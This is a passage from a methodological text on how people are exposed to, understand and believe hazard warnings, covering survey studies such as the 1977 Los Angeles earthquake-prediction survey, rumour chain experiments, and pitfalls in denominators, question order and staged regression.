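People with higher scores for warning information perceived more risk, but in Wei and Zhang's model, their greater knowledge of typhoons and greater trust in officials explain the link. After accounting for knowledge and trust, Wei and Zhang found that warning information made no detectable difference. If the causal directions in the model are right, giving more warnings to people who distrust the authorities would do little to change their view of the danger.

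The survey took place at one time, so the assumed directions of cause and effect may be wrong. Trusting officials probably leads people to pay more attention to official warnings, which would produce the same correlations. The sample was also far from typical of the island. The survey recruited participants through social media, the Red Cross and a university's mailing list; 78% had a bachelor's degree, and 91% had been through a disaster.

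The risk perception and official trust scores each mix things that need separate questions. Risk perception combined expected disruption to work, danger to property and danger to life with worry or fear of typhoons, and no item asked how likely a typhoon was or whether a warning was accurate. Official trust combined confidence in forecasters and expert analysis with confidence in the government's precautions. Trust in a forecast of a bad storm could raise a resident's perceived risk, while trust in precautions such as a sea wall could lower it. Wei and Zhang mention earlier research in which people with more trust perceived less risk, perhaps because those researchers measured a different kind of trust.

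### Consistency and confirmation

People find a warning easier to believe when different sources agree. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave. According to Mileti and Peek, 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. They still believed there was danger, but the conflict seems to have made them doubt the official account of how far it reached. A survey question that asked only whether they believed "the warning" would have missed this distinction. When officials have to change a warning, Mileti and Peek advise them to repeat their previous message and explain what is different and why.

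Confirmation by others has a similar effect. Mileti and Peek cite a 1961 study by Mack and Baker of responses to repeated air raid warnings, which found that people were more likely to believe a warning if their family was together when it came. People are also slow to believe a flood warning on a sunny day or when their neighbours are staying put. People warned of a distant catastrophe see no sign of it and nobody leaving, so low belief may reflect this lack of confirmation, even if the source is as credible as a flood forecaster.

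Mileti and Peek also report that women are more likely than men to believe warnings, though researchers don't fully understand why. In Hainan, women scored 17.0 out of 20 for perceived risk and men 15.0, a larger gap than between people with and without disaster experience (16.2 and 15.5). If a survey samples a larger share of women before a warning than after it, it could show a drop in belief even if nobody's belief changed.

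### Experience of warnings without the disaster

Many people have received warnings, though hardly anyone has experienced a rare catastrophe. Fischer, Huntsman and colleagues (2023), in *You Have to Send the Right Message*, showed 1,050 adults in Atlanta, Buffalo and Phoenix an experimental National Weather Service message written for Twitter. Each person's message warned of a tornado, a snow squall or a dust storm, chosen at random. It was either the standard version, which gave no advice on how to stay safe, or one of three versions that added this advice to the text, the graphic or both.

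Participants then reported how much they had experienced warnings of that kind, including news coverage of the hazard. Fischer and colleagues split them into a more experienced half and a less experienced half. Belief averaged 4.35 out of 5 in the more experienced half and 4.03 in the less experienced half, and experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in belief. Personalization did not differ significantly between the halves.

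Average belief was also higher for messages with advice in the text (4.29) than for the standard message (4.04). The gap between the two halves was 0.45 points with the standard message and 0.14 when both the text and the graphic contained advice. The narrower gap could be due to chance, but clear instructions may have given newcomers some of what others had learned from earlier warnings.

Personalization varied by hazard, averaging 3.40 for tornadoes and 3.10 for dust storms, but did not change with the added advice. Belief was about the same for all three hazards. These results suggest that belief and personalization had seemed impossible to tell apart at Parkfield at least partly because they were merged into one index.

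The separation between belief and personalization might be sharper with more precise questions. Fischer and colleagues' belief scale included "I should take action to protect myself", which measures agreement with advice, and "The threat is heading my way", which is close to personalization. Their personalization scale included the possibility that strangers might die. The researchers also could not assign experience at random, and people who follow the weather closely may both remember more warnings and believe new ones more readily.

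### Do false alarms destroy belief?

The evidence is mixed on whether repeated false alarms make people stop believing warnings, as emergency managers often fear.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false alarms. This is probably because residents there had become less inclined to take shelter, though casualty counts can't show whether they disbelieved the warnings or were tired of responding to them. Mileti and Peek accept that people eventually ignore sirens that keep malfunctioning without explanation.

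Mileti and Peek argue that a false alarm does little harm if officials explain it, and can even make people more aware of the hazard and better able to deal with later warnings. They add that the public prefers officials to err on the side of caution.

A false alarm about a catastrophe may not make people indifferent. In January 2018, an error during an exercise sent people in Hawaii a phone alert of an imminent missile attack. Rahn's dissertation cites research by Jones and Silver that found the alert affected residents' psychological wellbeing days later. Surveys after such an event should measure worry separately from trust in the next alert, since one could rise as the other falls.

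A warning of a small probability is usually followed by no disaster, even when the warning is correct. If each Nankai Trough advisory carries a 0.4% chance of a great earthquake within a week, there is a 96% chance that ten advisories in a row will pass without one. Someone who counts those ten as failures has misunderstood the warnings, but someone who understood them may also be tired of hearing them. An interviewer can distinguish misunderstanding from fatigue by asking, "Was the last warning wrong?"

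### Political identity

Political identity can affect belief when trusted political figures take sides on a warning. In 2017, some conservative commentators in the United States dismissed the official warnings about Hurricane Irma. In *Political Storms* (2020), Elisa Long, Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla used smartphone location data to estimate that likely Trump voters in Florida were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to evacuate than likely Clinton voters. They found no such gap in earlier hurricanes, so it seems to have come from the commentators' remarks rather than a lasting difference in how the two groups respond to storms. However, location data can't show whether the people who stayed doubted the forecast.

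Liberals and conservatives reported similar concern about AI in 2023 but diverged by 2026, which may be another example. Zaller's theory suggests that a gap caused by identity should be widest among people who follow politics closely. A gap of the same size among people who pay no attention to politics would suggest another cause, such as differences in age or where people live.

### Scoring belief when experts disagree

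Suppose three groups of engineers put the yearly chance of a large tsunami at 1 in 5,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 respectively, and the third group wrote the warning notice. An investigator could defensibly score a resident's answer by whether it puts the danger at least as high as the notice does, or by whether it falls within the range of informed estimates.

| Resident's estimate | Agrees with the notice | Within the experts' range |
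|---|---|---|
| No chance | No | No |
| 1 in 500 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 5 | Yes | No |

Agreement is the simpler score and the one that uptake requires. It measures whether people accept the warning's claim, and investigators can use it without deciding which engineers are right. But it rewards exaggeration. The resident who says 1 in 5 counts as a success, although even the engineers who wrote the notice would consider his figure too high, and a campaign could raise its score by frightening people. Campaigners may also come to assume that anyone who disagrees missed the message, including people who have read all three estimates and prefer the middle one.

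Scoring for reasonable confidence treats that person fairly. But somebody has to decide whose estimates count, and adding one engineer who says 1 in a million would pass nearly everyone who now fails for being too sceptical. People who guessed can also pass when the range is this wide.

Investigators can rely less on the range by testing how people reason. A resident's estimate for the next thirty years should not be lower than her estimate for the next ten. Ten quiet years are also very weak evidence against a 1-in-500 danger, so a resident who says they would settle the matter is reasoning badly whichever engineers are right. So is a resident who says no evidence could ever lower his estimate.

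The same probability question can measure both agreement and the share of people whose estimates fall within the experts' range. If agreement rises from 30% to 50% after a campaign while the share within the experts' range falls, many of the new believers now give estimates above that range. The campaign has increased uptake but moved the public's estimates further from the experts' estimates.

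## How far official and informal channels reach

People's trust in a source affects whether they believe its warning, but warnings often reach them indirectly. A seismologist's forecast may come through a radio host, a cousin or a leaflet in the mail. To compare channels, researchers need to measure exposure, comprehension and belief separately for each one, because a channel can do well on one measure and poorly on another. A leaflet might reach few households but explain the danger well to those who read it, while a rumour might reach the whole town but give the wrong date.

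Researchers also have to distinguish the channel from the source. A television station is an institution, but it can broadcast a psychic's forecast, and a friend can repeat an agency's alert word for word.

### Where people in Los Angeles heard about earthquakes

Early in 1976, scientists reported that the ground along the San Andreas fault near Palmdale, north of Los Angeles, had risen. Some thought this southern California Uplift, which newspapers called the Palmdale bulge, might precede a large earthquake. Other predictions, many with no scientific basis, circulated that year.

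Turner, Nigg and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles interviewed 1,450 adults in Los Angeles County between January and March 1977 for *Community Response to Earthquake Threat in Southern California* (1980). They chose addresses at random, then one adult at random in each household. Interviewers read out a list of media and asked whether respondents had heard about earthquakes, earthquake predictions or preparedness from each in the past year. Later they asked for the chief source of each prediction or warning the respondent remembered, which produced 1,788 answers.

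| Channel | Heard about earthquakes from it | Chief source of remembered announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 89% (news programmes) | 55% |
| Newspapers | 77% | 20% |
| Radio | 71% | 12% |
| Magazines | 42% | 2% |
| Books | 18% | under 1% |
| Other people | 9% (not on the list) | 10% |

Newspapers and radio reached nearly as many people as television, but far fewer people named them as their main source. Radio is often on in the background, which may be why many people heard about earthquakes from it but few relied on it.

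The state's material reached far fewer people than the news did. California's emergency office had distributed short television cartoons about preparedness, and utility companies had included pamphlets with their bills. Only 16% of respondents said they had heard about earthquakes from television commercials, the category meant to capture the cartoons, and 12% from pamphlets in the mail.

The 9% for other people is misleadingly low, because respondents had to volunteer that answer. When interviewers asked directly, 73% said they had talked with someone in the past year about the possibility of an earthquake in southern California. The two questions measure different things, since a person can discuss a danger she already knows about from television. But a survey that lists only media will understate the role of conversation.

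The figure can be much higher when the list of sources includes people. Clark, Stamm and Eblacas (1999), in *A Process Model of Risk Communication*, later asked Seattle-area residents which sources had informed them about global warming, and 58% of those who had heard of it chose family and friends. The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap between 9% and 58%, but it can't explain all of it, because the surveys also differed in topic, city and decade.

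In Los Angeles, conversation did not make up for limited media exposure among many of the poorest residents. Among people in households with incomes under $6,000, 41% had heard about earthquakes from two media or fewer, and 43% had not discussed a possible earthquake with anyone. In households with incomes between $20,000 and $40,000, the figures were 13% and 19%.

### What people knew about the uplift

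Turner and colleagues asked about the uplift in a sequence that roughly follows exposure, comprehension and personalization. They first asked an open question about any earthquake predictions, statements or warnings people had heard, and only 110 people (7.6%) mentioned the uplift. Interviewers then asked everyone else whether they remembered hearing about a bulge in the earth near Palmdale, which raised the total to 857. Aided recall was therefore almost eight times as high as unaided recall. Some of the additional people may have falsely claimed to remember the bulge, but others must have known about it without thinking of it as a prediction.

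The next question tested comprehension by asking what scientists were saying the bulge signified.

| Stage | People | Share of the whole sample | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the uplift | 857 | 59% | 59% |
| Knew that scientists linked it to a possible earthquake | 623 | 43% | 73% |
| Also expected at least some damage where they lived | about 367 | 25% | 59% |

The 623 people whose answers counted as correct include 157 who thought scientists were certain that an earthquake was coming, which overstated the scientists' confidence. If only "probably" and "might be" count as correct, comprehension among those who had heard of the uplift falls from 73% to 54%.

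Interviewers came closest to measuring belief when they asked how seriously people took the bulge as a sign of a coming earthquake. They asked everyone who had heard of the bulge, except the 88 people who thought scientists saw no connection with an earthquake. Of those asked, about 55% took it fairly or quite seriously, which is 29% of the whole sample. Like the risk identification question, this question mixes belief with priority.

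Regular newspaper reading predicted exposure much better than comprehension. About 66% of regular newspaper readers had heard of the uplift, compared with 44% of other residents. Among those who had heard of it, about 74% of the readers and 70% of the others understood its connection with earthquakes.

People who named a friend as knowledgeable about earthquakes were also more likely to have heard of the uplift. Interviewers asked whether anyone in the respondent's circle of friends seemed most knowledgeable about earthquakes, and 221 people named someone other than themselves. Of these, 71% had heard of the uplift, compared with 56% of people who could name nobody. Among those who had heard of it, 77% of the first group and 72% of the second understood what it might mean. Someone interested in earthquakes is more likely to hear about the uplift and to have friends who share that interest,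 so the friends may not have been the cause.

The gap between ethnic groups was much larger. About 68% of Mexican Americans had not heard of the uplift, compared with 31% of white Anglos. The area's main Spanish-language newspaper, *La Opinión*, had covered the Guatemalan earthquake of February 1976 extensively but almost completely ignored the uplift. Mexican Americans who had heard of the uplift were more likely than other groups to think it would mean damage where they lived. Lack of exposure was the main obstacle for Mexican Americans, and more coverage in Spanish would have been an obvious remedy.

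### The prediction that people remembered

When interviewers asked the open question about predictions, the most common specific answer was Henry Minturn's forecast of an earthquake on December 20, 1976. Minturn claimed scientific qualifications he didn't have. Television news carried his forecast on November 22, more than a week before newspapers first featured it. The predicted earthquake did not happen. One to three months later, respondents mentioned his prediction 619 times. If nobody mentioned it twice, 43% of the sample recalled it without help, while 7.6% recalled the uplift.

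Turner and colleagues attribute much of this to the recent date and the heavy coverage. The precision of the forecast probably also helped. Among the answers about Minturn, 46% gave the right date and another 29% gave some other date in December. James Whitcomb, a scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had announced in April 1976 that an earthquake might strike within a year. Only 8% of the answers about his forecast gave that period correctly, and almost half gave no date. The uplift came with no definite date, and 81% of the answers about it gave none.

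People therefore understood the unscientific prediction best, but only in the sense that they could repeat its content. They were much less clear about who had made it. Only 13 of the 619 answers named Minturn, 38% identified him as a scientist, and about 23% took him for a psychic or a religious speaker.

Respondents took the scientific announcements more seriously, but many more people remembered Minturn, so he still had more believers among those who answered without prompting.

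| Forecast | Unprompted mentions | Taken fairly or quite seriously | Mentions taken seriously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minturn | 619 | 31% | about 190 |
| Whitcomb | 105 | 48% | about 50 |

The 31% is hard to interpret because people answered after the forecast had failed. The survey doesn't fully support Turner and colleagues' conclusion that the media had greatly exaggerated public confidence in Minturn, because some respondents who had been worried in December may have forgotten it or been embarrassed to admit it by February. Newspapers in early December had reported anxious callers, including more than 1,000 to Caltech alone, but a thousand callers are very few in a county of about seven million, and many may have been calling to check the story, which is milling and doesn't require belief.

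People's belief in an announcement depended much more on who they thought had made it than on how much damage they expected. In a regression on 1,550 remembered announcements, expected damage explained 0.2% of the variation in how seriously people took them. The type of person they thought had made the announcement explained 8.4%, nearly all of it due to the difference between scientists and everyone else. Mistaking Minturn for a scientist could therefore have led more people to believe him, although the type of person still explained only a small share of the variation.

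### Conversation as a source and as a check

Television was the chief source for every type of announcement, including the unscientific ones. Respondents named it as their chief source for 55% of mentions of Minturn and 47% of mentions of scientific announcements, and named other people for 10% and 6%. The share for other people was highest, at 15%, for the old story that California would break off and slide into the Pacific. Rumours spread by word of mouth more often than scientific announcements did, but most of both came through the mass media.

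People took an announcement least seriously when they had heard it mainly from another person, though the differences between most channels were small. They took more than half of the announcements from magazines and books seriously, and about half that proportion of the announcements from radio. Magazines and books were the most believed channels but reached far fewer people. The higher belief may be due more to their readers than to the medium, because someone who buys a book of prophecies is probably already inclined to believe them.

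By contrast, respondents who had talked about predictions with more kinds of people, such as relatives, neighbours and co-workers, took more announcements seriously, even after Turner and colleagues controlled for concern about earthquakes. Friends may be better at confirming a warning that somebody has already seen on television than at delivering a new one. But people who believed a prediction may simply have had more reason to talk about it.

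Residents' conversations also differed in emphasis from newspaper coverage. In six local newspapers, 60% of earthquake mentions were about actual earthquakes around the world and 20% were about predictions. Among residents who had discussed earthquakes, 83% had talked about predictions and 65% about earthquakes elsewhere. A researcher who used newspaper coverage to estimate what people were hearing would have underestimated their exposure to predictions.

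### Which channels people use as their views develop

Clark and colleagues interviewed 512 randomly selected telephone subscribers in the Seattle area in May 1997, with a response rate of 55%. They sorted respondents by how far they had got in thinking about global warming, much as the Precaution Adoption Process Model does for precautions. About 12% had not heard of it, 22% had only heard of it, 11% had decided it was not a problem, and 30% had decided it was. A further 7% were thinking seriously about solutions, and 18% were fairly sure what to do.

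| Learned about global warming from | Had only heard of it | Not a problem | Definitely a problem | Thinking about solutions | Sure of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 84% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Television | 77% | 74% | 81% | 76% | 85% |
| Family and friends | 50% | 58% | 57% | 68% | 76% |
| Environmental groups | 36% | 49% | 37% | 74% | 63% |
| Workshops and classes | 14% | 27% | 21% | 38% | 34% |

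Newspapers and television reached people at every stage about equally, so whether people had learned about global warming from them was almost unrelated to what they thought of it. Personal contact and organized groups were more common at the later stages. The figures for people thinking about solutions are rough because that group had only 35 people.

The data can't establish that newspapers create awareness and friends create commitment, because people who already care about the climate join environmental groups, sign up for workshops and raise the subject with friends. The theory also looks doubtful because conversation apparently spread dismissal as well as concern. About 58% of those who thought global warming was no problem had learned about it from family and friends, as had 57% of those who thought it was definitely a problem.

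People who had learned about global warming from newspapers scored 2.50 on the study's index of concern, compared with 1.65 for those who had not. For television the scores were 2.44 and 2.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Clark and colleagues caution that the links between media and concern are correlations. Nearly everybody had used newspapers, so the newspaper comparison rests on only 46 people who had not.

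### Face-to-face contact in Chinese cities with chemical plants

*An Empirical Study on Hazardous Chemicals Risk of Urban Residents in China* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2021) compared mass media, social media and face-to-face communication by how much of each channel's effect on people's decisions works through understanding and perceived danger. It used 1,700 questionnaires from cities with many hazardous chemical businesses and a model adapted from Lindell and Perry's.

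In their model, a channel can influence a person's decision about how to respond in several ways. It can improve information processing, which combines exposure, attention and comprehension. It can raise threat perception, which combines how likely and how serious the danger seems with fear of it. Better processing can also raise threat perception, and the channel can affect the decision directly. Wang and colleagues added up the effects that pass through processing and threat perception and divided the total by the channel's coefficient on the decision:

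mediated share = (effect through processing + effect through threat perception + effect through both in turn) / channel's coefficient on the decision

Face-to-face communication had the largest mediated share, followed by mass media and then social media. These percentages describe the route by which a channel is associated with a decision, not how many people it reached or how many understood or believed the warning. A channel with a larger mediated share can still have a smaller mediated effect if its total effect is small, as these invented figures show.

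| Invented example | Coefficient on the decision | Part through processing and threat perception | Mediated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass media | 0.60 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Face-to-face | 0.30 | 0.09 | 30% |

Here face-to-face contact has the higher mediated share, but mass media have the larger effect, both overall and through understanding and perceived danger. Something similar may explain why Wang and colleagues ranked the channels differently by overall influence on decisions, with mass media first, social media next and face-to-face communication last. Their account is not entirely consistent, though, because in the same sentence they rank the mediated share of face-to-face communication highest and call the mass media path the most effective.

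There are other reasons to treat the ranking as tentative. The survey company distributed the questionnaires online, mainly through social media and bulk mailing, which probably left out many people who rely on neighbours or community meetings. The questions covered people's preferences among channels and their views of each channel's accuracy, stability and reach into daily life, so the study did not establish which channel had delivered a warning to anyone. Some of the indirect effects counted as significant only because Wang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.97 for the test statistic instead of the usual 1.96.

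### How information changes as people pass it on

Informal channels can change what a warning contains. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested this with a chain experiment, in which each person passes a message to the next. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, through the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg, and arranged them in 14 chains. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven with food additives, which they dread less.

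The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced the benefits and dangers of the topic, then wrote a message for the next person. The second person read only that message and wrote a new one for the third, and so on. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches of three people. The sixth person read the fifth person's message and the original articles in one branch, and only the message in the other. Coders counted positive and negative statements in all 154 messages.

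Messages about nuclear energy became more negative as they passed along the chains. The negative share also rose in the food additive chains, but not by enough to rule out chance. Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics, but their evidence for this is weak because a direct comparison of the two increases found no significant difference. The evidence is firmer that the nuclear messages were more negative overall, with 74% of statements negative across all positions in the chains, compared with 65% for food additives.

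On average, a statement about nuclear energy had a 37% chance of disappearing at each retelling and a 43% chance of being distorted. If every statement had the same 37% chance of disappearing each time, about 10% of the original statements would remain after five retellings (0.63⁵).

Distortion was 20% in the branch where the sixth person saw the original articles again and 61% in the branch where they did not. But in the nuclear chains, the messages written after seeing the articles again were still more negative than the first person's, and their negativity did not differ significantly from that of the other branch. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in negativity. Even so, an agency that publishes a balanced fact sheet after a rumour has spread may make the details people pass on more accurate without changing the overall impression.

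Participants also rated how dangerous the topic was before and after taking part. Ratings rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, with no difference between topics. People who received more negative messages raised their ratings more, and people who knew more about the topic beforehand raised theirs less. However, a more negative message could bring readers closer to the truth if the public had underestimated the topic's dangers.

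The experiment means that surveys need to score comprehension separately for people who heard a warning from others. Someone at the end of a chain has been exposed to the warning and may believe what she heard more firmly than the first reader did, yet be unable to state the original probability or advice. Interviewers can ask whether respondents got the warning directly or from somebody else, and score both groups' answers against the original text.

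Informal channels can carry official messages unchanged, as when people repost them on social media. *What it Takes to Get Passed On* (Sutton, Gibson and colleagues, 2015) examined 698 messages that 31 official Twitter accounts posted in the five days after two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Message content, message style and sender characteristics all helped predict how often the public reposted a message, and no single factor dominated.

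Sutton and colleagues treat reposting as a sign that people noticed a message and thought it worth sharing. Reposts are a better sign of attention than delivery logs, but they don't show that the people who reposted a message understood it. The number of reposts also doesn't equal the number of people reached, since one person may see the same message from ten friends while those friends' other followers miss it. Investigators can measure how much of the wording was lost by comparing copies with the original, but they need a survey to find out who read them.

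### Official warnings and unofficial predictions

Others made similar forecasts after Minturn. In 1990 Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, said there was a 50 percent chance of a large earthquake around December 3 in the New Madrid seismic zone in the central United States. In October, a panel of earthquake scientists rejected the forecast, but many schools closed anyway, and the earthquake did not happen.

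The rumour that a disaster would strike Japan in July 2025 began with a comic book by Ryo Tatsuki, who said her dreams had foretold it. It also spread widely in other parts of Asia, and airlines cut some flights from Hong Kong as bookings fell. Japan's weather agency told the public that nobody could predict the date and place of an earthquake. July 5, the date most people expected the disaster, passed without it.

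All three predictions named a day or a month, which made them easy to repeat and check. Scientists usually can't give a date. Japan's Nankai Trough advisory, issued less than a year before the rumoured date, described a small rise in probability over about a week. The Los Angeles results suggest that people will be less likely to remember the official version, even when they find its source more credible.

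School closures and cancelled flights are poor measures of belief in a rumour, even though officials and companies count them. A head teacher may close a school only because parents would keep their children at home. Booking figures also miss people who heard the rumour and dismissed it, some of whom may have first heard it through an official channel, in a denial. To compare a rumour with an official warning, a survey would have to measure exposure, comprehension and belief with the same questions for both, ideally before the predicted date. It would also have to ask who passed the claim on and who first made it.

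## Estimating the three stages together

Interviewers ask people whether they encountered a warning, what it said and whether they accept it. The same answers can suggest wide acceptance or near-total failure, depending on which group of people the analyst uses as the denominator when calculating percentages.

### Four belief rates from one survey

Suppose interviewers question 1,000 residents about the tsunami notice (all figures are invented). They find that 600 have come across the notice, 200 of those can state its content, and 120 of those 200 believe it. The interviewers also read the notice's claim to everyone else and ask whether they think it is true. Of the 400 people who have come across the notice but cannot state its content, 160 say yes, as do 120 of the 400 who have never come across it.

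| What the analyst reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief among all adults | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Belief among people who met the notice | 280 of 600 | 47% |
| Belief among people who understood it | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Uptake | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |

The conditional rates are 60% for exposure (600 of 1,000), 33% for comprehension (200 of 600) and 60% for belief (120 of 200), and multiplying them gives the 12%. A council could truthfully quote the 60% to praise its notice, and a critic could quote the 12%. The belief rate also depends on how "don't know" answers are treated. If 30 of the 200 people who understood the notice answered "don't know", leaving them out would raise the rate from 60% to 71%.

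Denominators can shrink quickly in real surveys. In August 2008, a plant in Fleurus, Belgium, that made radioactive material for hospitals accidentally released radioactive iodine, and the authorities advised people nearby not to eat vegetables from their gardens for two weeks. Perko (2012) analysed home interviews from the following summer with 1,031 adults across Belgium and 104 people living near the plant, in *Modelling Risk Perception and Risk Communication in Nuclear Emergency Management*.

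| | Belgium | Near Fleurus |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 1,031 | 104 |
| Remembered the accident, with its place and date | 163 | 95 |
| Gave answers that Perko could score for acceptance | 110 | 67 |

The national acceptance scores therefore cover about 11% of the people interviewed. People who had heard of the accident but forgotten where it happened were counted as never having received the news, so the count of 163 probably understates exposure.

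Which group looked better informed depends on the denominator. Among people who remembered the accident, 58% of the national group knew that the radioactive material had a medical purpose, compared with 34% of the neighbours. National media had reported that hospitals were running short of the material, and local media had not. Among everyone interviewed, the figures were about 9% for the national sample and about 31% for the neighbours.

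### Adding up belief by route

People who believe a warning's claim may have reached that belief by three routes. They may have heard the warning and understood it, heard it and misunderstood it, or never heard it. Total belief is the sum over the routes:

total belief = (share who heard and understood × their belief rate) + (share who heard and misunderstood × their belief rate) + (share who never heard × their belief rate)

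| Route (same invented survey) | Share of adults | Belief rate | Contribution to total belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard and understood | 20% | 60% | 12 points |
| Heard and misunderstood | 40% | 40% | 16 points |
| Never heard | 40% | 30% | 12 points |
| Total | 100% | | 40 points |

In this example, seven in ten believers never understood the notice, so total belief is a poor guide to how well the notice is working. Suppose the council rewrites the notice so that half of the people who had misunderstood it now understand it, and 60% of them come to believe it, the same rate as among the others who understand. Uptake doubles from 12% to 24%, but total belief rises only from 40% to 44%. If the council instead does nothing and a disaster film raises the belief rate among people who never heard of the notice from 30% to 45%, total belief rises to 46% and uptake stays at 12%.

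The gap between the 60% and the 30% doesn't measure the effect of the notice, because people who already thought the beach dangerous may have read it more carefully and would have believed its claim anyway. The 30% is also hard to interpret, because those respondents first heard the claim in the interview. Some were reporting a belief they already held, and others were judging how plausible the claim sounded.

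### The order of the questions

Interview questions also give respondents information, so the order of the questions affects all of these rates. A defensible order is unaided recall, aided recall, comprehension, then belief.

Unaided recall has to come first because any mention of tsunamis would give away the answer. Aided recall comes next, with a foil item in the list, before respondents learn enough about the notice to think they remember it. In the comprehension test, respondents should explain the notice in their own words before they see any true-false items, because those items reveal some of its content. For example, a respondent who reads "True or false: you should wait for a siren" learns that sirens are an issue.

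Asking about belief earlier would avoid that lesson but cause other problems. The belief question has to state the claim, which gives away part of the comprehension test. Answering it may also commit people to a position. Someone who has just called the warning nonsense may then describe it as sillier than it is, or be reluctant to admit never having read it. Asking about exposure last is worse still, because by then every respondent has seen the warning. The organisers of a Harvard event for a book about advanced AI, for example, asked about earlier exposure only after the event.

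A drawback of the recommended order is that the comprehension test may change the belief measured after it. Investigators can measure this effect by letting a random half of the sample skip the test. If 46% of those who took it believe the notice and 40% of those who skipped it do, the test probably raised belief by about six percentage points. Detecting this effect takes more than 500 people in each half, because at that size chance alone could produce a six-point gap.

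Perko's interviewers followed roughly the recommended order, asking about the accident, then its details, then acceptance. But the acceptance questions themselves gave respondents information. For example, interviewers asked whether respondents believed that radio-iodine could cause cancers other than thyroid cancer "even if the authorities" had reported differently, which revealed the authorities' position. All the acceptance statements also suggested that the accident was worse than officials had claimed, so respondents who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would have counted as rejecting the official message.

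### Regression one stage at a time

To find out what predicts success at each stage, analysts can use sequential logistic regression. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a person's characteristics. It works with odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. The sequential version fits a separate equation for each stage:

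log odds of passing stage j = a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> × predictor

The analyst first takes all 1,000 respondents and predicts who came across the notice. She then drops the 400 who did not and predicts which of the remaining 600 understood it. Finally, she keeps only the 200 who understood it and predicts who believed it. Each stage has its own coefficient b, so a trait can matter a lot at one stage and not at all at another.

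Suppose regular newspaper reading has a coefficient of 1.39 for exposure and zero for the later stages. This coefficient multiplies the odds of exposure by four, which would raise the chance of encountering the notice from 50% to 80%. If 40% of exposed people understand the notice and half of those believe it, uptake is 10% among non-readers and 16% among readers (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5), a difference that comes entirely from exposure.

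The belief equation leaves out people who came to the same belief without hearing or understanding the warning, so the model explains uptake but not total belief. To explain total belief, an analyst also needs separate belief equations for people who misunderstood the warning and people who never heard it.

Effects are harder to detect at the later stages because fewer people reach them. A correlation has to exceed about 0.06 among 1,031 people before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, but about 0.19 among 110. *Using Bayesian Sequential Logistic Regression to Model the Organ Transplant Selection Process* (2026) applies the same kind of model to patients moving towards a transplant and offers a partial solution. It treats each stage's coefficient as an overall effect shared by all the stages plus a deviation for that stage, so estimates for stages with few cases also draw on data from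 the others. For warnings, pulling the estimates towards a shared effect could obscure a trait's opposite effects at different stages, which McGuire expected for knowledge.

### People who reach a later stage are a selected group

The model's main weakness is that people who reach a later stage differ from those who dropped out. In an invented town, 1,000 residents read a newspaper and 1,000 do not, and half of each group is interested in natural hazards. Among those who come across the notice, 70% of the interested and 20% of the uninterested believe it, and reading a newspaper does not change either rate.

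| Invented example | Readers | Non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Interested people who met the notice | 450 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Uninterested people who met the notice | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Everyone who met the notice | 850 | 450 |
| Believers among them | 395 (46%) | 290 (64%) |

In a regression limited to people who encountered the notice, reading a newspaper would appear to roughly halve the odds of believing it. Newspapers brought the notice to many people with no interest in it. Hardly any uninterested non-readers came across it, so the non-readers who did were mostly hazard enthusiasts. If the survey had measured interest, the analyst could have compared interested readers with interested non-readers and found no difference in belief. But no survey measures every trait that, like interest, affects both exposure and belief.

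Selection can also hide a real benefit. Among Los Angeles residents who had heard of the southern California Uplift, regular newspaper readers were only slightly more likely than others to understand it. Reading may have improved comprehension more than this if the non-readers who had heard of the uplift were unusually interested in earthquakes.

Sociologists of education encountered this problem when studying how pupils move from one level of schooling to the next. Holm and Jæger (2009), in *Selection Bias in Educational Transition Models*, note that most such studies found that family background matters less at each successive level. The economists Stephen Cameron and James Heckman argued that selection might produce this pattern. Children from poor homes who reach university entrance may be exceptionally able or determined, so they do about as well from there as richer classmates.

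The same doubt applies to the Belgian results. *Insights into the reception and acceptance of risk messages* (2014), the published version of Perko's study, reports that knowledge was the driving factor only for reception, while trust, attitudes and perceptions such as dread mattered most for acceptance. That is plausible, but about five in six people in the national sample failed to recall the accident, and knowledgeable people were more likely to recall it. Those who recalled it despite knowing little may have been unusually worried or attentive, which could have hidden an effect of knowledge on acceptance. Near Fleurus, 91% recalled the accident, so selection could distort the results much less there, but the 67 scored respondents are too few to show whether knowledge affects acceptance.

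Xie (2011), in *Values and Limitations of Statistical Models*, explains that differences between people bias these models in two ways, by making the groups at successive stages incomparable and by making the outcomes incomparable. Odds ratios can differ between stages even when the predictor has not changed, because they depend on how much people vary in ways the model leaves out. Suppose a clear map raises comprehension from 20% to 50% among poor readers and from 50% to 80% among good readers. The odds ratio is 4 in each group. In a town with equal numbers of both, comprehension rises from 35% to 65%, and the odds ratio is only 3.4. The gain is 30 percentage points in all three cases, so investigators who compare stages should report percentage points as well as odds ratios.

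### Remedies for selection

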